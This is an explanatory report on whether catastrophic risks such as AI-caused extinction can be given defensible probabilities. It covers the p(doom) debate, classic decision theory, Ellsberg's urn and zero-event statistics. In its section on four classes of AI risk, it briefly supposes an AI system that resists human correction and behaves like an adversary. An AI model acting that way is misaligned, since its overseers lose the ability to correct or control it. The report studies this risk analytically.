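# When a Catastrophic Risk Can Be Defensibly Quantified

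## What it means to put a defensible number on a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk assessment estimates the probability of a very large loss, such as a reactor meltdown, a dam failure or human extinction. Engineers have calculated such probabilities for industrial hazards since the 1970s. For other dangers, the published estimates rest on individual judgement and differ widely. The best-known current case is human extinction caused by artificial intelligence. People in the AI industry call its probability p(doom), which became the subject of a public quarrel in September 2026.

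On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreed. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But he considered current risks low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026).

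Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepted that AI poses serious risks but objected that no data, model or observation supported the 10% figure. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID could study populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but nobody has similar evidence for extinction by AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, drew the same contrast with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on a century of aviation records. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, pointed out that nobody has a formula for p(doom). Some of the people who give such estimates agree. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers an estimate is making a wild guess.

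The figure was also ambiguous for reasons unrelated to data. "Above 10%" sets only a minimum, so it fits 11% and 99% equally well. Shendruk's article at one point restates Hubinger's decade as "by 2030", but a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years comes to about 1% a year, or roughly 4% by the end of 2030. Wright noted that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The two numbers may be consistent, since the older one had no ten-year limit and "existential" often covers outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control. But a reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether Hubinger became more hopeful or answered a different question.

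In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asked what a sensible estimate would even look like. Answering that requires first defining what is being estimated.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote for readers who were fighting over nuclear power. They broke a risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would the consequences be? Each line of the answer is a triplet, a scenario *s* with its likelihood *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of lines:

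R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has the same product as the certainty of killing one person, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike. They proposed sorting the scenarios by severity and adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting curve shows, for every level of damage, the chance of at least that much.

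Seen this way, Hubinger's figure is one point at the far end of a curve. It gives no probability for an AI disaster that kills a thousand people, or a million, and it combines all the ways the same outcome could happen.

The list of scenarios is never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents, said they worried less about the accidents on its list than about those its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a line called "other" to the table, with its own probability. We always know that nothing on that line has happened yet, because anything that had happened would have its own line. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, then determines how much the years without such an event should lower the probability of "other". For a reactor design that has run for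 decades, they may lower it considerably. For AI they lower it less, because the systems in use during those years were weaker than the ones people fear.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts how two standards define risk. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is the definition that fits catastrophes.

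### Randomness and ignorance

The *p* in the triplet can cover two different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose somebody has tossed an ordinary coin 10,000 times and got heads on very nearly half the tosses. A second coin has been bent with pliers and has never been tossed. A sensible person might put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both coins.

The 50% for the ordinary coin reflects randomness, or aleatory uncertainty. The process is known, but the outcome still varies, and more study will not help. Most of the uncertainty about the bent coin is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. It might land heads nine times in ten or one time in ten, and a few minutes of tossing would show which. If each coin comes up heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the ordinary coin barely moves, while the estimate for the bent coin jumps to 11/12, about 92%, assuming every possible bias was treated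 as equally plausible at the start.

Kaplan and Garrick handle this by giving the two ideas separate names. "Frequency" is the share of heads over many tosses, a fact about the coin. "Probability" is a state of knowledge. One can then draw a probability curve *p*(φ) over the possible frequencies φ, and the chance of heads on the next toss is the average of that curve:

P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

A probability curve with a narrow spike at 50% and one that is flat from zero to 100% both average 50%. The argument for having analysts publish the full curve is that the average alone doesn't show this difference.

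A 10% estimate of the chance of extinction is ambiguous. It could come from someone who has studied the process and thinks it ends badly one time in ten, or from someone who gives 10% credence to a theory on which disaster is nearly certain and 90% to a theory on which it is nearly impossible. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside AI laboratories can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear a Boeing safety chief quoting one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

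Scholars disagree about whether ignorance on this scale rules out a number altogether. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities help people compare and update their beliefs, but objects to publishing them as if they were backed by evidence. Kaplan and Garrick defend such numbers more strongly, arguing that probability exists to handle a shortage of data. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, anyone can be 0.632 confident of drawing 632 or lower, and a person can use that same degree of confidence to describe a horse race that will happen only once. The economist Frank Knight, by contrast, reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty.

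Kaplan and Garrick's view is permissive, but they still hold that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same curve. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10% to 25%. Some of that gap may come from differing definitions, since, as Scribner notes, "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation to others. If Kaplan and Garrick are right, the rest must come from different evidence or faulty reasoning, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

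### What makes a number defensible

In this report, a risk estimate is defensible if an outsider can trace how it was derived, its error range is stated and supported, and some observation could show it to be wrong.

A traceable derivation lets a sceptic find the step they reject. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) describes a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client has a right to be angry even if the guess was sincere, because a professional who states a probability in their own field implies that a well-understood procedure produced it. People expect such a procedure because they are used to rain forecasts and surgical odds. Hubinger's post offered no procedure, so his critics had no particular step to dispute and could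 attack only his credentials, his motives or the whole practice of giving such numbers.

A traceable estimate can still be wrong. The Reactor Safety Study laid out its scenarios and probabilities in great detail, but the expert committee that reviewed it in 1978 still criticized it, mainly, according to Kaplan and Garrick, over the uncertainty of its risk curves. An error range needs its own evidence, which can come from the number of past events, the measured spread in component failure rates, or the size of the same forecasters' past errors. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, has said that his p(doom) moves between 5% and 50%. He is candid about his doubt, but nothing shows that the truth is more likely to lie inside that range than outside it.

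Exposure to refutation is the hardest requirement to meet. Harford describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to tie the prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. But if a prediction of extinction comes true, nobody is left to mark it correct, and if it fails, we learn very little. Suppose you give equal credence to two forecasters, one who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and one who puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the ten years, your credence in the first should drop only from 50% to about 47%, because the first gave survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%.

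So any refutation has to come from events short of the catastrophe. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds lost up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Harford argues for this design on the grounds that people can observe the smaller losses, which may reveal something about the larger ones. But a forecaster with an excellent record on thousand-death accidents has shown skill at forecasting extinction only if similar causes drive both.

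An indefensible number can still be accurate. Hubinger's 10% could turn out to be close to a better-informed analyst's estimate. Axios was consistent in calling the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" while judging it reckless, in the same article, not to take them seriously.

### Six conditions

Some risks lend themselves to defensible numbers far more readily than others. Six features of a risk are plausible reasons why:

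- Repeatable events give a frequency something to be a frequency of, such as flights, reactor-years or drawings from a basket.
- A stable generating process, one whose chances stay the same from the period observed to the period forecast, makes the past informative about the future.
- Frequency data supply the estimate itself, and the number of recorded events largely determines how wide the error range must be.
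- Decomposability into estimable steps allows an analyst to reach an event that has never happened by combining the chances of smaller events that have.
- The absence of an adapting adversary means that nobody is studying the defences, or the estimate, in order to get round them.
- Observable precursors, events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe, allow people to check an estimate before the catastrophe arrives.

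A number may not need all six. The Reactor Safety Study made up for a missing record by breaking accidents too rare to count into component failures and operator errors, then estimating their probabilities from those. It is much less clear what could substitute for a stable process or for a list of the ways a system can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that nuclear and aerospace methods work because analysts can specify and bound the failures in advance, which they cannot yet do for general-purpose AI. It adds that the standard methods for pricing cyber risk assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

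### Four classes of AI risk

P(doom) combines dangers that meet these conditions to very different degrees, so it helps to consider them separately. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Misuse risk is harm from people who use AI to do damage. Their examples include faked video for political disruption and drones used as mobile bombs. Accident risk is harm from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road.

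They argued that this pair leaves out what they called structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives and institutions around it, even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Their historical example is the European railway network of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and, on one reading, helped to bring on the First World War. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made one state's missiles and submarines easier to track, that state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system.

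A fourth class is loss-of-control risk, which is harm from AI that people cannot correct. The 2019 scheme would probably count it as a kind of accident. It deserves separate treatment because people can count car crashes and repair the cars, but if a system resists correction, they lose the chance to learn from its first failure. Unlike a faulty braking system, it may also behave like an adversary.

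A real case can fall into more than one class. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The company was considering cuts to the self-driving unit, and the engineers feared that jerky braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. An analyst who classified the death as an accident and estimated only the sensors' failure rate would have missed the cause.

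### Why people want the numbers

Lawmakers have begun to define catastrophic risk in law. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, defines it by deaths and dollars of damage. This definition establishes which outcomes count, but not how a developer should estimate their likelihood. Jackson and colleagues observe that SB 53, like the European Union's AI Act, largely leaves the methods of assessment open.

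The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to calling for a figure. The Code is voluntary and offers companies one way to comply with the Act, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, as the chairs who led the drafting of that chapter explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The chapter calls for these providers to map the pathways by which a model could cause large-scale harm, then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. But the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, so a company may offer a percentage, a score on a scale or a verbal description. The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues report that the field has not agreed on what those are.

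## Knight, Keynes and the argument over whether every uncertainty has a probability

The EU's Code lets a company choose between a percentage and a verbal description. Economists and philosophers have disagreed for a century about whether a percentage can always be given. Between the world wars, Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes argued that nobody has a basis for assigning a probability to some uncertainties. But in the same years, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently concluded that anyone who chooses consistently already has a probability for everything, even if they never state it.

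### Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) tried to explain why businesses earn profits when perfect competition should push prices down to costs. Chance alone can't be the reason. Knight borrowed the example of champagne makers, who lose some bottles to bursting. Nobody knows which bottles will burst, but the share hardly varies, so the makers include the loss in the price, as they do with wages. Fire insurance gives building owners a similarly predictable cost by pooling their losses. A hazard that people can pool becomes a fixed cost, so profit has to come from uncertainty that they can't pool.

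To isolate that remainder, Knight sorted probability judgements by how people arrive at them.

*A priori* probability comes from calculation. If a die is known to be perfect, it would be pointless to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find the chance of a six, because the result wouldn't change anyone's mind. Businesses almost never encounter this kind of probability.

Statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can work out from first principles what share of a town's buildings will burn next year, so an insurer tabulates past fires. Since no two buildings are alike, the insurer divides them into narrower classes and adjusts the rate for a particular building by judgement. The result still describes the group, and Knight thought nobody would confidently assert that one building's chance of burning on one day "really" has a definite value.

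People rely on estimates when they have no valid basis for sorting cases into classes. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. He calculates what he can, forms an opinion of the outcome, and often forms a second opinion about how far to trust the first. He might put his confidence at three in four. Knight accepted that people do this all the time and that their actions depend on it, but he denied that the three in four is a measurement. Measuring the manufacturer's chance of error would require a table of similar decisions and their outcomes, and the decision is too unusual for anyone to fill such a table. The estimate has the form of a probability but lacks the group of cases that would give the fraction its meaning.

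Knight used "risk" for the first two kinds and "uncertainty" for estimates. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty.

Knight also made a concession that his later followers tend to leave out. An analyst who can't collect many cases of manufacturers extending their factories can still collect one manufacturer's decisions of every kind and count how often they were right. Knight thought firms do this informally when they decide whom to promote, and it is also the idea behind scoring forecasters on their records.

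Knight also conceded that when only a single case is at issue, the distinction between a measured risk and an unmeasured uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. Someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were even. Measurement is useful because it allows cases to be pooled, and Knight found it hard to imagine a sensible person treating any one case as wholly isolated, except when his whole fortune or his life was at stake. Human extinction is that exception on the largest scale, since no insurer can pool the loss with others like it. On Knight's reasoning, a lone decision-maker should treat a measured 1% and a guessed 1% alike. But governments have to persuade other people, so the source of the number matters a great deal to them.

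### Keynes on what nobody can calculate

Knight accepted that a manufacturer could express his uncertainty as a fraction, but Keynes doubted that this was always possible. In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article replying to critics of his book, Keynes (1937) used "uncertain" to describe the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, the date at which a new invention will become obsolete, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. On these, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so.

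Keynes had held a version of this view since his early work on probability, which he understood as a relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it. He saw no reason why every such relation should have a number, or even a place in a ranking. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he argued, sometimes rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely. A walker may then as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

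Underwriters at Lloyd's of London will quote a price on nearly anything, but Keynes argued that they don't need to know its probability to do so. His example was the *Waratah*, a ship that vanished in South African waters. The rate for reinsuring her rose as time passed and fell when search vessels set out. It rose again when somebody found nameless wreckage, then fell when people remembered a ship that had once drifted for two months without serious damage. The quotations ran at 75%, 83% and 78%, and Keynes doubted that two equally intelligent brokers with the same evidence would have agreed on them. An underwriter doesn't need that agreement, because to make money he only has to believe that the probability is lower than the premium.

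Keynes also discussed a lawsuit from 1911. A newspaper ran a beauty contest that drew 6,000 photographs. Readers were to vote for 50 finalists, from whom Seymour Hicks would choose 12 winners. One finalist never got a reasonable opportunity to keep her appointment with him, and she sued for the value of her lost chance. That chance was 0.2% if she counted as one of 6,000 entrants, but 24%, or 120 times as much, if she counted as one of 50 finalists.

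This is the problem of the reference class, the set of cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to base a probability on. Keynes thought the larger class absurd, because the plaintiff had already got through the voting. But the smaller class left out her first place in her own district, which must have improved her chances, and all evidence of Hicks's taste. The court reached a number by ignoring evidence that nobody knew how to weigh. Keynes regarded this as rough justice and didn't object.

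Keynes thought that people must still act when they cannot know the future, and that this need makes them behave as if they had weighed each possible outcome by its probability. He said they do this by treating the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, assuming that current prices and opinion are correct, and copying one another. He expected opinions formed this way to change suddenly and violently because they have so little basis.

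### Why a consistent chooser always has a probability

Ramsey, de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage started from what a person would do and set aside the question of what evidence supports a number.

De Finetti defined probability through bets. If a ticket pays £100 when some event happens, your probability for the event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, divided by £100. The event can be a one-off. As *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains, de Finetti justified probability without any assumption about repetition, by requiring only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent. Prices are coherent if no opponent can combine them into a set of trades, known as a Dutch book, that loses you money whatever happens.

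Lloyd's prices from August 1912 show how a set of bets can guarantee a loss. Lloyd's quoted 60% to insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidency, 30% against William Taft and 20% against Theodore Roosevelt. Suppose Ann thinks these are fair prices for tickets that each pay £100 if the named man wins, and she buys all three for £110. Ignoring the minor candidates, exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses £10 whoever wins. If her prices had been £40, £30 and £20, a bookmaker could have bought the three tickets from her for £90 and collected £100. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her prices add up to £100.

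Combined events bring in a further rule. Suppose Ann revises her prices to £55, £25 and £20, but would also pay £50 for a ticket that pays if either Taft or Roosevelt wins. The bookmaker sells her that ticket for £50 and buys the separate Taft and Roosevelt tickets from her for £45. If either man wins, she receives £100 and pays out £100. If Wilson wins, nobody pays anybody. She is £5 down in every case. To avoid this she has to price the combined ticket at the sum of its parts:

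P(Taft or Roosevelt) = P(Taft) + P(Roosevelt)

These are the ordinary rules of probability. A bettor whose prices break them is exposed to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. De Finetti showed that following the rules prevents this.

In 1954, Savage derived probabilities from preferences between actions whose results depend on something unknown, without using tickets or prices. For example, you might prefer winning a prize if it rains tomorrow to winning the same prize if a ball drawn from a hundred numbered balls shows 30 or lower. If you switch to the balls when the 30 is raised to 40, your probability of rain is about 40%, and a lottery with more balls would locate it more exactly. Savage proved that if your preferences meet a list of consistency conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. One condition is that you can always compare two options.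 Another, the sure-thing principle, is that when two options give the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect your choice between them.

This is a powerful reply to both economists. If Knight's manufacturer can choose between a prize if the new factory pays for itself and the same prize on a draw of the numbered balls, he too will switch to the draw at some point as the number of winning balls rises. Someone who says with Keynes that we simply don't know whether war is coming must still decide whether to hold government bonds. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, considered the ability to form conjectures and act on their probability the most constantly useful of our logical faculties. On his view, a person who declines to state a probability still has one, but has given up the chance to check it against their other probabilities.

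### Ellsberg's urn

The argument depends on its consistency conditions, and Daniel Ellsberg found a simple case in which sensible people break them. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. You choose between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
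| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically choose A over B, because they know how many red balls there are. They also choose D over C, because they know that black and yellow together make sixty. Now look for probabilities that would explain both choices. Preferring A to B requires

P(red) > P(black)

Preferring D to C requires

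P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. No mix of black and yellow balls is consistent with both choices, and no attitude to money explains them, since every bet has the same two possible payments. The choices violate the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so what it pays should not affect either choice.

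Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that many reasonable people neither follow Savage's conditions in such situations nor wish to. Nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from their choices, even approximately. He still considered their behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple rule could describe it. For instance, people who judge each bet by its worst possible mix of balls would make these choices.

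Savage's defenders can reply that the choosers are making a mistake that a bookmaker could exploit. Suppose Ann holds bets B and C, which together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour. She pays $1 to exchange B for A, then $1 to exchange C for D. A and D together also pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, so she has paid $2 for the same payoff she already had.

The trap works only if she considers each exchange separately. Anyone who adds up the whole holding can see that the exchanges change nothing, and will refuse to pay. The Dutch-book argument assumes that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. Bets on an urn of unknown contents give people a reason to reject that assumption, because the unknowns in B and C cancel when the two are held together. De Finetti also assumed a single price for buying and selling. If Ann will pay no more than $20 for a ticket on black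 and sell one for no less than $45, she can protect herself from sure loss without having any one probability for black. So a person can coherently assign a precise probability to every event, but doesn't have to do so to avoid a Dutch book.

### Coherent and unsupported

Savage's conditions don't give a risk analyst enough, even if she accepts all of them. Coherence only requires that one person's probabilities fit together. Ann's prices of £55, £25 and £20 for the 1912 candidates are coherent, but so are £1, £1 and £98. Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom is coherent as long as he gives 0.01% to the alternative. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from him, or from someone who coherently puts the chance at one in a million, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either estimate. It establishes that a person can have a probability for an unprecedented event, but not that the evidence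 supports that probability, which is what an outsider cares about.

De Finetti's followers can explain how evidence changes a person's probabilities. Suppose, using the bent coin again, that two people disagree sharply about the chance of heads. One begins as if she had already seen one head in ten tosses, so she puts it at 10%. The other begins as if he had seen nine heads in ten, so he puts it at 90%. They then watch the same hundred tosses, of which fifty come up heads. Her estimate is now 51/110, about 46%, and his is 59/110, about 54%. After a thousand tosses, half of them heads, their estimates differ by less than one percentage point. Their starting opinions now hardly matter, which explains why a probability based on a long record looks like an objective fact to everyone who has studied that record.

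There is no such record for extinction. Bets also can't measure how likely someone thinks it is, because a ticket that pays £100 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its owner, whatever probability she assigns. She could bet on survival instead, but the price she would accept would then depend partly on how much she values having money to spend before extinction.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Knight was willing to call the manufacturer's confidence a "subjective" probability, and de Finetti did not need to claim that the manufacturer had measured anything. The remaining dispute is over how far other people should rely on such a number, especially when somebody proposes to make them pay because of it.

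### Can a state act on a guess?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a state should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. They wrote that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by arguing inductively from past cases, deductively from a theory of how the event comes about, or subjectively from her own judgement. They examined the published probabilities and concluded that all three approaches fail.

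Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class of similar past events. For catastrophic risk from AI, the proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster is unsure about.

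Deduction requires a model good enough to replace the missing cases. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and everything else about the man's behaviour is predictable. Physics provides a similarly good model for asteroid impacts. For AI, several works have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions held, they would not show whether such a system could be controlled.

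The remaining option is to rely on judgement. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction by 2100. At the end, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the forecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. A good record on other questions doesn't settle the matter either, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction risk, and the usual scoring rules barely penalise a habit of exaggerating very small probabilities.

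The paper has no objection in principle to giving one-off events a probability, and it doesn't object to companies or academics making such forecasts. It does object to governments limiting people's freedom based on contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It argues that a government owes an explanation for a restriction, above all to the people it burdens. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, it owes that explanation to the people and firms who would have used them. Citing a forecaster's 10% estimate is not enough unless the forecaster can explain the reasons for it.

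This supplies what Knight left out. A person deciding alone may act on a guess because she answers only to herself, but a minister has to give the people affected something they can examine.

But a government that does nothing has also made a choice. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. The essay calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident in this claim.

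Some arithmetic shows how much of a judgement inaction implies. Suppose a safety rule costs £1 billion and would halve the probability *p* of a disaster that costs £1 trillion. Counting only expected losses, the rule is worth having if

0.5 × *p* × £1,000 billion > £1 billion

which means if *p* is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule on these grounds is acting as though *p* were lower than that. It has committed itself to no particular number, only to one side of a threshold, rather like Keynes's underwriter. This often makes the decision easier than the forecasting debate would suggest. If every estimate that anyone can defend lies between 1% and 12%, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If they run from 0.01% to 12%, it does.

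Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this sort of calculation when the loss is vast, with some reason. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, the threshold drops almost to zero, and the policy then depends on differences between tiny probabilities that nobody can support. They compare the result to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes any chance of God's existence decisive. They want governments instead to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

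The essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so it sets aside the ways in which forecasters might underestimate the danger. That rule is reasonable for coercion but less convincing for hazards, because the people a disaster would kill are harmed too, and nobody has justified that harm to them. The duty to justify restrictions counts heavily against a costly ban supported only by a published percentage, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small.

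A second reader raised a problem for both sides. To judge a policy, a government needs the probability of disaster with and without it. For climate change, analysts can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell. A single p(doom) estimate includes some guess about how hard people will try to prevent the disaster, but those who give the estimate rarely state that guess.

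### A boundary or a scale

Knight and Keynes both described a gradual scale between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty, although they are famous for drawing a line between the two. Knight wrote that estimates differ from statistical probabilities as "a matter of degree only", with every gradation between a perfectly uniform group of fire hazards and a wholly unique judgement. He doubted that either extreme ever occurs, because insurers never find perfectly similar buildings and a manufacturer can always find some earlier factory to compare with his own if he defines similarity loosely. Keynes moved from roulette through life expectancy and the weather before he reached war. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's lack of a reference class is a difference of degree, not of kind.

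So Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is better understood as a matter of degree. Every reference class involves judgement, but some involve far more than others. A forecaster therefore can't dismiss Knight's objection just because some judgement is always needed, and a sceptic can't reject a probability merely because the event is new.

One way to place a risk on the scale is to vary the reference class within reason and see how much the estimate changes. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents it might change by about 20%, which an insurer can cover with a slightly higher premium. In the beauty contest it changed by a factor of 120, but everyone could see why the 50 finalists were the better comparison. For extinction by AI, the candidate classes are so remote that they hardly yield numbers. Forecasters who rely on judgement instead differ by a factor of 100 or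 more, and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

How well founded a probability must be depends on its use. An underwriter can work with a price that is too high, and a jury can award damages based on 12 chances in 50. A government that wants to forbid something needs a figure it can defend to the people it restricts. Insurers got such figures by tabulating fires for years and sorting buildings into ever narrower classes, but they still had to assume that next year's fires would resemble those in the table.

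## Counts of past events and the stability of what produces them

An insurer who watches 10,000 similar houses for a year and counts 40 fires will estimate each house's chance of a fire next year at 0.4%. That estimate is usable only if every house has the same chance of burning, a fire in one house doesn't affect the chance of a fire in another, and the chance stays the same next year.

The estimate becomes more precise as the number of independent events grows. When fires are independent, a count of 40 typically varies by about its square root, a little over six. Doubling that gives a 95% range of roughly 28 to 52 fires among 10,000 houses, or 0.28% to 0.52%. Four fires among 1,000 houses would also give an estimate of 0.4%, but with a range of about 0.1% to 1%. If all 40 houses stood in one wooden terrace and burned on the same night, the insurer would have seen only one event and would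 know far less than it would from 40 independent fires.

The estimate can predict future fires only if the causes of fire stay stable, and data from more houses can't make up for a change in them. If the town replaces its oil lamps with electric light in January, the insurer can no longer use even a precise estimate of the old fire rate to predict future fires.

### When the count is zero

For the worst catastrophes the count is usually zero, and dividing zero by *n* would make them impossible. Statisticians instead look for the largest *p* that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible. If each year independently carries a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that at 5% gives:

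(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p* when *p* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without a disaster. At 30 safe operations, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, so the surgeon could still have a death rate of nearly one in ten.

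If *p* were above the limit, a record with no disasters would occur less than one time in twenty. The limit is not a best estimate of *p*. An analyst who started by treating every value of *p* as equally plausible would put the chance of disaster on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2), about a third of the limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever else the analyst knows, and warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

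Adding the limits for separate risks can make the limit on their total far too high. Suppose nobody has seen any of ten kinds of disaster in 300 years. The rule limits each kind to 1% a year, and the ten limits add up to 10%. But at 10% a year, we would expect about 30 disasters in those 300 years. Counting all ten kinds together gives a limit of 1% for the total. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the effect of adding the limits as pessimism that compounds beyond the intended 5% level.

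Supporting a claim that a disaster has a chance below 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 event-free years, because 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of event-free years, must be no more than 1/10,000. That is about six times as long as written records have existed. Observing many similar objects shortens the wait. For example, 3,000 dams observed for ten years also provide 30,000 dam-years, if the dams are alike and fail independently. The wait can't be shortened this way for human extinction, because there is only one humanity to observe.

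### A billion flight hours

According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

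The figure started from a count of past accidents. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had occurred at a rate of about one per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure, and divided the rate of accidents from system failures by a hundred.

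Nobody can confirm the result by counting, because the 3/*n* rule requires three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly that many. The training firm Sassofia (2024) gives the European wording, under which such failures should be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

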